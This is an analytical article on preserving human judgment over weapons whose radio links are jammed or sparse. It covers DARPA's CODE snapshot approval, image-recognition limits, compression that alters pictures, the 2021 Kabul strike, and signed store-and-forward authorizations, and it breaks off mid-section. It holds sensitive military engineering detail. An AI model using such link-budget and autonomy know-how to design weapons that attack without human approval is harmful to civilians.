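# Human control of weapons over intermittent and low-bandwidth links

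## What a weapon link carries and what a human decision needs

Armed drones, uncrewed boats and other remotely operated weapons depend on a communications link, usually radio, to the people responsible for them. Over a good link, an operator watches live video, steers the weapon and decides when it strikes. Over a sparse link, meaning one that is intermittent, low in bandwidth or both, the operator gets an occasional picture or line of text, or nothing for an hour. The military can then give up the attack, let the weapon's software select and strike targets by itself, or try to fit a human decision into the limited contact. Engineers and military planners have proposed several ways to do this. Whether any of them preserves human judgment depends on how much the link can carry and how much a person needs to know before deciding to attack.

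### Why links become sparse

A jammer transmits on the frequencies that a weapon's radio uses, so that the receiver cannot pick its signal out of the noise. Because jamming works on receivers, a drone close to an enemy jammer may not receive its operator's commands while the operator, many kilometres back, still receives the drone's pictures.

Links also fail without enemy interference. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a drone twice as far away delivers a quarter of the signal. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block the straight path that most high-rate radio links need, and a drone diving at a target often drops behind them in its last seconds. Operators sometimes choose not to transmit, because any transmission can reveal the position of the weapon or the person controlling it.

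Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that drones make movement close to suicidal in a belt along the front in Ukraine. A Ukrainian commander puts the belt's depth at roughly 25 kilometres on each side of the line, and others put it at 15 to 20. Inside the belt, jamming routinely cuts the operator's link, and drones with automatic terminal guidance finish the attack without it. The operator's role then often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes ten seconds to cover 300 metres, and nobody can call it back during that time.

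Three quantities describe a link. Bandwidth here means the amount of data the link carries per second. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. Availability is the share of time that the link works at all.

Over a link that carries 10,000 bits per second, for example, an operator would receive a text message of 100 characters (800 bits) in under a tenth of a second and a small still image of 20 kilobytes (160,000 bits) in 16 seconds. Thirty seconds of compressed full-motion video at 2 million bits per second comes to 60 million bits, which would take 100 minutes to arrive over the same link.

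Jamming tends to push a link down this scale before it kills it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that the highest error-free data rate of a noisy channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the radio channel in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. Take a channel one megahertz wide. With a signal 15 times stronger than the noise, the ceiling is 4 million bits per second, ample for video. If a jammer raises the noise to a hundred times the signal, the ceiling falls to about 14,000 bits per second, which rules out video but still passes a still image in some 11 seconds. At ten thousand times the signal about 144 bits per second remain: a text message gets through in six seconds, and the image needs more than eighteen minutes. Real radios fall short of these ceilings, and many cheap ones have no slow, robust mode to fall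 back on, so they simply lose contact. The formula also treats the jammer as plain random noise, and a clever jammer can do worse damage than that. Still, there is a wide band of conditions between a video link and no link.

Links with the same percentage availability can have very different delays. A link that works for six seconds in every minute and one that works for six minutes in every hour are both available 10 percent of the time. A request made at a random moment waits an average of about 24 seconds for the first link to open and about 24 minutes for the second, by which time a vehicle may be in another town.

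### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one attack on one target, from selecting the target to using force. The sequence must also include finding the target beforehand and assessing the result afterward, because a person can act at every step.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do over the link |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | Direct the search to an area, or call it off |
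| Identify | Software or a person works out what the object is | Inspect an image, ask for another view, correct a label |
| Decide | A person or a program settles whether to attack | Approve, refuse or wait |
| Attack | The weapon releases a munition or flies into the target | Abort, while a message can still arrive in time |
| Assess | Sensors or people establish what the attack did | Judge the damage, stop further attacks |

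Each step has different link requirements. An approval or refusal fits into a few bits, so its size is almost never a problem. Most of the data flows from the weapon to the person, at the identify step. An abort command also takes very little data, but it needs low latency and an open link in the final seconds, when terrain and jamming are most likely to block the link. A drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot report the result, so assessment needs another sensor.

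Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by the person's role in this sequence. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves. A person *on the loop* supervises a weapon that attacks by itself, and can stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* gives examples of all three. A human controls the Predator drone. More than thirty nations have defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision, because the attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it, without human approval.

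These labels assume that the link works. When it breaks, a weapon with a person in the loop stops attacking, but a weapon with a person on the loop carries on. That person is then out of the loop until the link returns, even if the manual still describes them as on it. Officials can also use the labels loosely. Carey cites a British armed forces minister who insisted on a human in the loop and also on being able to "take the human out of the loop when required."

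### What the person has to judge

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do more than recognize an object. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* are duties of care under which, according to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the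 harm would be excessive.

A sparse link affects some of these duties more than others. To judge distinction, a person mostly needs to see the object and how it behaves. Judging proportionality requires seeing the surroundings and knowing the target's value to the operation. No camera on the weapon can show that value, but the staff at headquarters may already know it. Cropping the picture tightly around a vehicle saves bits and helps with distinction, but it removes the view of the street needed to judge proportionality. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to meet because it requires both fresh information and a channel for the order to stop.

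Much of the evidence about a target can lie in how a person behaves, as an episode from Scharre's service on a sniper team in Afghanistan in 2004 shows. A girl of five or six walked a long, slow loop around his hidden team with two goats, glancing at the soldiers as she went. The team took her to be spotting for Taliban fighters, who arrived soon after, and the soldiers later realised that a chirping sound they had heard was her radio. On Scharre's reading of the law, she was taking part in hostilities and was a lawful target. Nobody on the team considered shooting her. A still image would have shown only a child and two goats, and the person judging it would have refused the attack for the wrong reason. If the image had come with the label "enemy spotter", that person would have had very little to check the label against.

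Judgment also draws on knowledge that never passes through the link. Scharre describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles at its highest confidence level. Petrov thought five were too few for a real first strike, so he called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. He reported a malfunction. He was right, but he had a second source and a few minutes to consult it.

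Diplomats and lawyers have tried to put the required quality of judgment into a phrase. Article 36, a British campaign group, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013, and by the following year it had become a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition it risked being a catchphrase, and derived one from the way people use existing weapons. It has three components:

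1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable in practice, and its operators have the training to control it.

This definition does not require live video or any direct view of the target. Horowitz and Scharre discuss a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only processed sensor data, and they count this as meaningful control. The example gives only limited support to the case for sparse links, because an enemy aircraft in open sky has few civilians around it, and a symbol on a display may give the pilot nearly all the information that matters. A symbol is less likely to be enough for a truck in a market. Militaries can settle design, testing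 and training long before launch, without a link, so a low-bandwidth link most threatens sufficient information, followed by conscious decision when requests arrive quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who treat meaningful human control as a design principle for complying with existing rules from people who want it as a separate legal requirement, so that a weapon could obey every existing rule and still be illegal. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, uses different wording. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the policy, notes that it does not ban autonomous weapons. What counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the setting, and the person may exercise the judgment when launching the weapon instead of when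 it strikes. This makes the American standard much easier to meet over a broken link than a rule that someone must approve every attack.

In September 2026, a UN expert group adopted by consensus a text affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). In November, the review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), but states did not commit to binding rules (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

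### Whether a low data rate is enough

Scharre writes that militaries might build autonomous weapons because these could keep fighting when jamming cuts them off from their controllers. Bradford Tousley disputes the premise in the same book. He directed the office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that ran CODE, a program for drones that cooperate under jamming. He argues that jamming will not be everywhere all the time, and that some communication will survive at a low data rate, which can be enough to keep a person involved in the decision.

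The physics mostly supports his argument. A jammer's signal weakens with distance, like any transmitter's, and a jammer that transmits constantly risks being attacked. By Shannon's formula, a link can carry a few thousand bits per second even through heavy noise, if the radio can use that capacity. The weak point is location, because defenders put their jammers around the things worth attacking. A link that works for most of a flight may fail at the place where the weapon needs an answer.

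Carey concludes the opposite, that approval of every attack is "effectively dead" as the main safeguard. Approval assumes a link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Tousley's point addresses only the link. An operator who needs 20 seconds to judge a still image properly can judge three a minute without rest. A link of 10,000 bits per second already delivers nearly four images a minute, so a faster link would add requests without helping this operator judge more of them. Ten drones that each propose one target a minute would overwhelm both the link and the operator.

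Carey goes further and calls a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions worse than none, since an operator who approves targets in seconds is only formally endorsing the machine's judgment. That seems too strong. If the weapon holds fire whenever no approval arrives, a lost link means the military misses an attack, without harm to bystanders. He also concedes that deliberate approval is still possible in quieter areas and with fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that nobody can jam. His complaint about hurried operators is more serious, but it is an empirical claim that he supports with operators' reports and no measurements. He proposes making the decision before the flight, by setting maps and time windows that the weapon carries.

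The schemes for keeping a person in contact with the attack itself differ in what the link must carry and what the operator must do. In an approval scheme built on target snapshots, the weapon sends a small compressed image with a label and attacks only after a person says yes. Store-and-forward authorization holds the request and the answer at each end until a link opens, but this adds a delay between the decision and the attack. With scheduled check-ins, the weapon's permission to attack expires at a set time unless a person renews it. In a veto scheme, the weapon attacks unless a person's refusal reaches it in time, so the link has to carry only the refusal.

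## Approving targets from compressed snapshots

DARPA, where Tousley worked, developed the parts of a snapshot approval scheme in CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a program that ran from 2014 to 2019. The drones of that time needed a constant link to a pilot, a sensor operator and many analysts. But DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) described the goal of having one person command six or more aircraft, which would divide the work among themselves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) reported that the agency planned to spread about $54 million among contractors over three phases.

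DARPA's notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), includes cruise missiles and decoys in the term "unmanned aircraft." A drone can circle while its commander studies a picture, but a missile already burning fuel on its way to a target has much less time to wait.

### How a person approves a target in CODE

Scharre reviewed the program's technical specifications for his book *Army of None*. Developers could count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander, roughly the speed of a 1997 dial-up modem. DARPA also told them to provide a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset", meaning a handful of small images of the proposed target cropped from larger ones. The chipset was meant to let the commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase DARPA took from Directive 3000.09. The directive does not require a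 person to approve every attack, so a contractor could meet this specification with a system that did not require it either.

In May 2016 a video of the operator's interface appeared online. As Scharre describes it, an engagement runs like this:

1. The operator commands four groups of two to four aircraft each. He draws a box on the map and orders one group to search for and destroy all anti-aircraft artillery inside it.
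2. The aircraft fly into the box and divide the search among themselves.
3. When they find a suspected target, the software proposes a classification and the operator clicks to confirm it, for example "Confirm AAA" for anti-aircraft artillery. This does not yet permit an attack.
4. A few seconds later a tone announces a strike plan. In the video the plan names an SA-12 surface-to-air missile system, with 90 percent confidence and a photograph. A small diagram below the photograph marks the area of estimated collateral damage. A hospital lies just outside it.
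5. The operator clicks "Yes", which approves the attack.

The operator uses one click to confirm what the object is and another to approve striking it here and now. An operator can be certain that the object is a missile launcher and still refuse the strike because of a nearby hospital.

Only the photograph in the strike plan needs much bandwidth. The command station can store the map, including the hospital, before take-off, and software can draw the damage area from a few coordinates and the type of weapon. The photograph is also the operator's only way to check the software, which produces the label, the confidence figure and the damage estimate. If a confidence figure of 90 percent is accurate, one in ten targets with that score is something else, and the operator has to spot the error in the photograph. The stored map can show a hospital but not a crowd that gathered outside it that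 morning.

In its 2015 announcement, DARPA also gave the supervisor the option of sending the team to collect more data instead of answering yes or no. The notice to industry lists different sensors and viewing angles among the benefits of flying in a team, because they improve identification. One aircraft can photograph a vehicle from the front and another from the side, or in infrared. Collecting more data is probably the most useful response to a doubtful case, but every extra view uses more of the link's capacity.

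### The data budget of a snapshot

Scharre estimates that a usable picture of a military object and its surroundings is 10 to 20 kilobytes. The table shows how long such pictures take to send at CODE's design limit and at 2.4 kilobits per second, the data rate of the first Iridium satellite phones.

| What the weapon sends | Size in kilobits | Time at 50 kbit/s | Time at 2.4 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
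| Text of 100 characters | 0.8 | under 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Image of 10 kilobytes | 80 | 1.6 s | 33 s |
| Image of 15 kilobytes | 120 | 2.4 s | 50 s |
| Image of 20 kilobytes | 160 | 3.2 s | 67 s |
| Three crops of 15 kilobytes | 360 | 7.2 s | 2.5 min |
| Ten seconds of video at 2 Mbit/s | 20,000 | 6 min 40 s | 2 h 19 min |

At 50 kilobits per second, the link could deliver 25 mid-sized pictures a minute, far more than one person can judge carefully. At 2.4 kilobits per second, it delivers little more than one a minute, so the operator has to wait for the next picture.

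The times in both columns are underestimates. A radio that works through jamming sends extra bits so that the receiver can repair errors, and adding one extra bit for every useful one doubles all the times. Aircraft also share the link. If six aircraft split 50 kilobits per second equally, each gets about 8.3, and a 15-kilobyte picture takes over 14 seconds to send. Designers can let one aircraft at a time use the whole link, but the others then have to wait, possibly with a moving target in view.

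Interruptions matter more at the low rate. If the link opens for only 30 seconds at a time, a picture that needs 50 seconds never fully arrives unless the radio can resume where it stopped. An ordinary JPEG file fills the picture from the top down, so a broken transmission shows the upper part of the scene sharply and the rest not at all. A progressive JPEG starts with a coarse version of the whole scene and sharpens it, so a broken transmission may still show the operator enough to refuse a target, even if not enough to approve one.

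### What CODE's aircraft do when the link fails

Under a pure approval scheme, the weapon holds fire unless it receives approval. CODE did not have this rule built in. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes an interface that displays a new plan and then, depending on "pre-set mission rules", either carries it out directly or waits for the commander, so approval was a setting. A second video that Scharre discusses shows it switched off for one kind of target. Two teams of aircraft are flying to a missile site that a person has chosen when an unexpected high-priority target appears. One team diverts to attack it without asking permission, under the commander's general supervision.

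In three weeks of flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a human commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, and could supervise them at first. The testers then degraded or cut off communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives "without live human direction". They found and engaged both planned targets and targets that appeared during the mission, behind a simulated air defence network. DARPA does not mention any human approval of the targets that appeared during the mission.

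The final demonstration in February 2019 followed the same pattern, with six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones over four runs. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019). A team using CODE could lose contact and still share information and adapt to new targets and threats.

In DARPA's demonstration, the default when the link failed was to carry on within limits that people had set beforehand. The aircraft released no real weapons and were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the planned ones, so the tests are little evidence of how well the software would perform in combat. They do show that the same software can require approval while the link works and proceed without it when the link fails. DARPA then handed CODE to Naval Air Systems Command, which also offered it to the other services, and whoever adopts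 the software has to choose the default. An operator who has been approving every target may not know which default applies when the link fails.

The need for speed gives commanders a reason to switch off human approval even when the link works. Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, describes the argument that an AI that has to send a picture and wait for a human will lose to one that does not. The US Army's experiments suggest otherwise. Matty, who worked on the Army's software for flagging possible threats, told Breaking Defense that keeping a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink". He said the arrangement even sped up the mission, because the software did not flood the user with false detections or have to send all the streaming video.

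Matty was describing his own project and gave no timings. His claim is plausible for a parked missile launcher, where five or ten seconds make little difference, but against an incoming rocket they would use up most of the time available.

### What a person can recognize in a small picture

The case for snapshots rests on Scharre's observation that people recognize objects well even in poor images. He writes that an untrained person can discern trucks or military vehicles in a fuzzy picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes. He gives no error rate, but there are old measurements to test the idea against.

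In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's Night Vision Equipment Branch, published a way to predict whether an observer can make out a target. Observers looked at military targets and at patterns of dark and light bars through the same image intensifiers. Johnson expressed each visual task as the number of cycles (pairs of one dark and one light bar) that an observer could resolve across the target's critical dimension, usually its smaller side. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the number of cycles at which a group of observers succeeds half the time. The last column converts these cycles to pixels at two pixels per cycle, the minimum for a digital image.

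| Task | What the observer settles | Cycles across the target | Pixels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 |
| Orientation | Which way it faces | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 3 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 |
| Identification | Which member of the class, such as an M60 tank | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 13 |

Nobody should approve an attack on a 50 percent chance of having read the picture correctly. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, published an equation for other probabilities:

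P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

N is the number of cycles the observer can resolve across the target, and N₅₀ is the number from the table. When N is twice N₅₀, E is 4.1 and P is about 94 percent. Identifying a vehicle with that probability takes about 26 pixels across its smaller side.

P applies when the observer has unlimited time. To get the probability of success within t seconds, the model multiplies P by 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time an observer needs to find the target. When t equals τ, the probability is 63 percent of P. A crop centred on the target saves the operator most of this search.

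These figures fit easily into a snapshot. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) compresses a test photograph to 0.46 bits per pixel with ordinary JPEG. At that rate, 15 kilobytes hold about 260,000 pixels, a square of roughly 510 by 510. If a vehicle 2.5 metres high is 26 pixels tall in the picture, each pixel covers about 10 centimetres and the whole picture about 50 by 50 metres. In theory, then, an operator can identify the vehicle and see the street around it in a picture that takes 2.4 seconds to send over CODE's link.

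In practice the margin is smaller. Heavy compression blurs fine detail, so 26 pixels no longer carry 13 cycles. Sjaardema and colleagues also point out that Johnson's numbers were a rough guide that he did not expect people to use outside his own branch. Later experiments found many factors that the numbers leave out. Observers confused similar aircraft more often from some angles than from others, and they recognized the same vehicles better against foliage than against sand. Identifying an F-100 fighter depended on seeing particular features, such as its engine intakes, so a picture can have plenty of pixels and still not show the features needed to identify the target. Johnson's model also tends to overestimate how well observers perform with noisy images.

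Observers differ widely. In a 1969 experiment on reading small letters and digits, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 percent. Models of target recognition generally leave out such differences, which Sjaardema and colleagues consider the models' most common weakness. If a commander reads that a picture format gives 94 percent recognition, that figure is an average across observers, and the person on duty may be one of the weaker ones.

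Another 1969 study, by Levine and colleagues, favours small pictures. Observers identified aircraft better as the number of scan lines across the target rose to 12, but not significantly better beyond that.

Scharre's claim therefore holds up for vehicles in daylight photographs if the image is reasonably clean and the enemy is not using decoys, but it does not hold up for radar images. Militaries use synthetic aperture radar to see through cloud, building up an image from many pulses as the aircraft flies past. Scharre notes that the grainy results often push the limits of human recognition. According to the description of TRACE, another DARPA program, the false-alarm rate in radar images is unacceptably high for both people and machines. On an overcast day, a CODE operator might be approving targets from images that a specialist could not read.

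### Compression that changes the picture

The compressed images discussed so far are visibly blurred where detail has been lost, but some compression methods produce a sharp image of something that was not there.

In July 2013 a Xerox office machine scanned a building plan and produced a copy in which one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traced the error to the machine's compression method. The machine cut the page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one patch from each group to use in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, a 6 could come back as a crisp 8. A safer version of the method also stores the differences between each patch and its replacement, but Xerox seems to have left out this step.

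Xerox first advised customers to use the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at those settings, and the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Users had missed it because the false digits looked exactly like real ones. A crop of a single vehicle offers few of the contextual clues that let Kriesel catch his examples: the room sizes made no sense, and a cost table that should have risen steadily had an 85 where a 65 belonged.

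Newer methods can make this kind of mistake with any part of a photograph. In learned compression, one neural network reduces the image to a short code and a second generates a picture from the code. Engineers train the two together, with a score that rewards both closeness to the original and a natural look. The more weight they give to the natural look, the more plausible detail the second network can fill in.

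Hofer and Böhme inspected 552 reconstructed images from five learned compression schemes and found that every scheme changed the meaning of some images. In one reconstruction, the digits 2264-7668 became 2254-7664 and were still clearly legible. In a JPEG of the same file size, the digits were hard to read, so a viewer could at least tell not to trust them. Other reconstructions removed the brake lights from a braking car, the cross from a church tower, and the people from a park.

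The park picture used 0.17 bits per pixel. At that rate the 510-by-510 snapshot shrinks from 15 kilobytes to about 5.5 and takes 18 seconds instead of 50 to send over a link of 2.4 kilobits per second, so designers of weapon links have a strong reason to want these methods. Hofer and Böhme found that errors mostly affect small details, seemingly at random, while single large objects against flat backgrounds suffer less. A compressed snapshot would probably still show a tank in a field correctly, but it might misrepresent the people standing near it. Symbols worry Hofer and Böhme most, because a slight change of colour or shape can reverse their meaning. They did not test military images, but the red cross on the roof of an ambulance is a small coloured symbol of this kind.

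Their study shows that such errors happen but doesn't measure how often. The examples come from manual inspection, the taxonomy is provisional, and many images had no errors. The schemes' developers generally acknowledge the danger and warn against critical uses.

No technical fix fully solves this problem. Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, argue that with too few bits, a lossy method must either invent detail or produce pictures that look unnatural. Their system varies the amount of invented detail with the picture's content, guided by a model of user preferences. That makes sense for holiday photographs, but for a target snapshot the unnatural picture is better, because an operator who sees a smear where the people should be can ask for another view.

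### What the crop leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful snapshot shows only the object, moment, angle and framing that the weapon's software selected. The software also determines which objects the operator never sees, so an operator who reviews only proposed targets cannot tell if it ignores ambulances in one district but proposes them as targets in another.

This selection makes the operator's task harder than a recognition test suggests. If software examines 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers, and flags all ten plus one in a hundred of the others, the operator receives about 110 pictures. About 100 of them show something harmless that resembles a launcher closely enough for the software to flag it. Johnson's observers did not work from pictures preselected in this way. A strict confidence threshold, like the one Matty credits with sparing users many false detections, reduces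 the number of pictures, but the remaining false alarms will tend to be the most convincing ones. They also arrive labeled, and people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Widening the frame reduces detail. In the 50-metre picture, where a pixel covers 10 centimetres, a person's shoulders seen from above are about five pixels across. If Johnson's values hold for people, an observer would recognize that shape as a person only about one time in five. A rifle about 5 centimetres thick covers half a pixel. To show the weapon clearly, the software might need pixels of one centimetre, and the same 15 kilobytes would then cover a square 5 metres wide. The operator could see what the person is holding, but not whether he is standing in a trench or a schoolyard. Sending two crops at different scales would show both for twice the data, which is worthwhile at 50 kilobits per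 second.

Engineers who work on semantic or task-oriented communication try to avoid the trade-off by sending only the parts of an image that matter for a stated task. A drone might spend 12 of its 15 kilobytes on a box of 100 by 100 pixels around the vehicle, which would arrive almost intact. The other 250,000 pixels would share 3 kilobytes, or about a tenth of a bit each, less than in Hofer and Böhme's park picture when its visitors disappeared. This can work very well for recognizing a vehicle, but judging proportionality also requires seeing the bystanders, who are in the part that the software has classed as background. A designer would have to list people near the target as relevant content, and the method would then preserve detail only for those people whom the drone's software had detected.

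Stills also don't show movement. Jessie Chen and Jennifer Thropp's 2007 review of more than 50 studies of frame rate supported a threshold of about 15 frames a second for many perceptual and control tasks. CODE's link delivers one mid-sized snapshot every 2.4 seconds. Between two snapshots, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres, most of the way across the frame, and a person can raise both hands and lower them again.

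A designer can restore some information about movement with little data. A vehicle's positions over the past half hour, recorded every ten seconds at eight bytes each, take up 1,440 bytes. Sending them takes a quarter of a second over CODE's link and five seconds over the 2.4-kilobit link. The operator would learn that a truck had come from a depot or stopped at a clinic. But the track has the same weakness as the label, because the operator cannot check whether the software followed the same truck throughout.

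### From recognizing a vehicle to judging a person

The law offers some guidance on when a snapshot can be enough. Additional Protocol I treats an object as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage. An SA-12 launcher qualifies largely by its nature, so recognizing it correctly settles most of the question of distinction. The rest of the decision concerns the launcher's surroundings. The CODE video probably uses air defences as its example because they are targets of this kind.

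A pickup truck is military only through its use. Fighters and farmers drive the same models, so an operator can correctly identify the make and year and still not know whether the truck is a lawful target. Bridges, warehouses and apartment buildings raise the same difficulty. The operator needs evidence of what people have been doing with the object, often over hours, and a better picture of the object does not provide it.

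The gap is even wider when the target is a person. Johnson's tasks end at identification, and a picture cannot show, at any number of cycles, that someone belongs to an armed group, is taking a direct part in hostilities or is trying to surrender. A rifle is evidence, but civilians in many places carry rifles. The girl with the goats in Afghanistan gave herself away by her movement rather than her appearance.

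Snapshot approval therefore suits a fairly narrow class of targets: distinctive military equipment in places with few civilians, imaged by a camera rather than radar. That class includes many of the targets CODE was meant for. For other targets, the operator either refuses nearly everything or relies on the label.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

A full video link does not solve this problem by itself. On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military had intelligence that another attack was coming, possibly involving a white Corolla.

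American drones had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. At 2 million bits per second, eight hours of video from a single drone amount to 7.2 gigabytes, as much data as 480,000 snapshots of 15 kilobytes. The people watching could see the car and the men loading it well enough, but they mistook his stops for an attacker's errands and the containers in his car, which almost certainly held water, for explosives. Each new stop seemed to fit that explanation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law.

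The intelligence about a white Corolla led the viewers to expect a particular target before they saw the footage, as a label on a target snapshot does. Eight hours of footage did not change their minds, and an operator with one still picture and a confidence figure has less evidence with which to question the label.

Video could still have helped in this case. Said also reported that a child was visible at the site two minutes before the launch, although a viewer could easily have missed the child. A snapshot from ten minutes earlier could not have shown the child, but CODE's link could have carried 50 new snapshots in two minutes. An operator would have had a chance to stop the strike if the software had kept sending pictures of the courtyard after selecting the car as the target, and somebody had been checking them for people.

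## Authorizations that arrive late

An operator can approve a snapshot over CODE's link within seconds because the link stays open while the operator studies the picture. Many sparse links close before the operator can answer. A drone behind a ridge may have contact only when another aircraft flies over, and a satellite in low orbit is in view for perhaps ten minutes. Store-and-forward authorization is meant for links like these. The network holds each message until a link opens, so the scene may have changed by the time the weapon acts on the answer.

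### From request to attack

An engagement under this scheme runs as follows:

1. The weapon's software finds a possible target and writes a request. It contains a picture, a label, the target's position, the time of the picture and a number that identifies the request.
2. The weapon stores the request until it has contact with a relay, such as another drone or a satellite. The relay holds it until it can reach the command post.
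3. A person examines the request and approves it, refuses it or asks for another view.
4. The answer travels back, perhaps by a different route and after another wait.
5. The weapon checks that the answer is authentic, that it has not expired and that it still fits what the sensors show. If any check fails, the weapon holds fire and can send a new request.

The weapon also has to do something between steps 2 and 4. A drone that circles over the target can keep it in view, but it uses up its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down. If the drone leaves, it has to find the target again before it can act on the answer.

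### What an authorization has to contain

On a live link, a simple "yes" is enough because it is clear what it refers to. A network that stores messages can deliver them late, twice or in the wrong order, so an authorization sent over one has to state its own limits.

| Field | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target identity | The missile launcher in request 417 | Attacking a different object from the one the person saw |
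| Place | Within 200 metres of a given point | Following the launcher into a town |
| Time limit | Impact no later than 14:20 | Acting on an outdated judgment |
| Conditions | Launcher in view, no people detected within 100 metres | Attacking after the scene has visibly changed |
| Number of attacks | One, by drone 3 | Using one approval for repeated strikes |

The software can tie the approval to the exact picture with a hash, a short code that is computed from the image file and changes if anyone alters a single pixel. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets the weapon detect forged or altered answers. An enemy could still record a genuine approval and transmit it again an hour later, so the weapon has to store the request numbers it has already used.

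All this fits in roughly 130 bytes. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, a common type of signature is 64, and the other fields take about 35. Sending them takes less than half a second even at 2.4 kilobits per second, so saving bandwidth is not a good reason to leave out the limits.

A careful message format does not prevent every error. Suppose a person approves an attack at 14:00, learns at 14:05 that the building is a clinic, and sends a refusal that arrives before the approval because it took a faster route. The weapon must order the two messages by when they were written, and it must store the refusal, or the approval will start the attack when it arrives. A limit on the number of attacks is also hard to enforce across several weapons. If three drones that cannot communicate with each other each receive permission for "one attack", they may carry out three. Giving permission to one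 named drone prevents this, but if the enemy shoots that drone down, the others have no permission to attack.

### How a network discards old messages

Ordinary internet software is built for an unbroken path between sender and receiver and times out after a short silence. Engineers developed delay-tolerant networks for space missions and other settings where no such path exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the current standard for these networks, Bundle Protocol version 7, as RFC 9171 in 2022. The protocol packs data into "bundles", which each node on the route can store until the next link opens.

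Every bundle carries a creation time and a lifetime in milliseconds, and nodes delete the bundle once its age exceeds that lifetime. A sender without an accurate clock can use a separate age field, to which each node adds the time the bundle has spent there and in transit. This helps when jammers block satellite navigation, which many devices also use to set their clocks.

The lifetime field keeps very old approvals out of the network, but it covers only one message's journey, so it cannot guarantee that an approval reflects a recent judgment. A request with a ten-minute lifetime may reach the command post after nine minutes and wait another five for a free operator. The answer starts a new ten-minute lifetime and may take nine minutes to arrive. Neither message has expired, but the information behind the approval is 23 minutes old. The weapon could then store the approval for another hour,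 because the lifetime field no longer applies after delivery.

The signed authorization therefore needs its own deadline, counted from when the picture was taken. If the limit is ten minutes and the person answers after seven, the authorization should stay valid for three more. The deadline should apply to the impact, not the launch. Otherwise a missile could launch one second before the authorization expires and strike five minutes after it expires.

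### How quickly a judgment goes stale

Staleness is how much the scene may have changed between the collection of the information a person judged and the moment of attack. The delay, T, includes every wait for the link, the time the operator takes and the weapon's flight to the target. A simple model shows how the risk grows with T.

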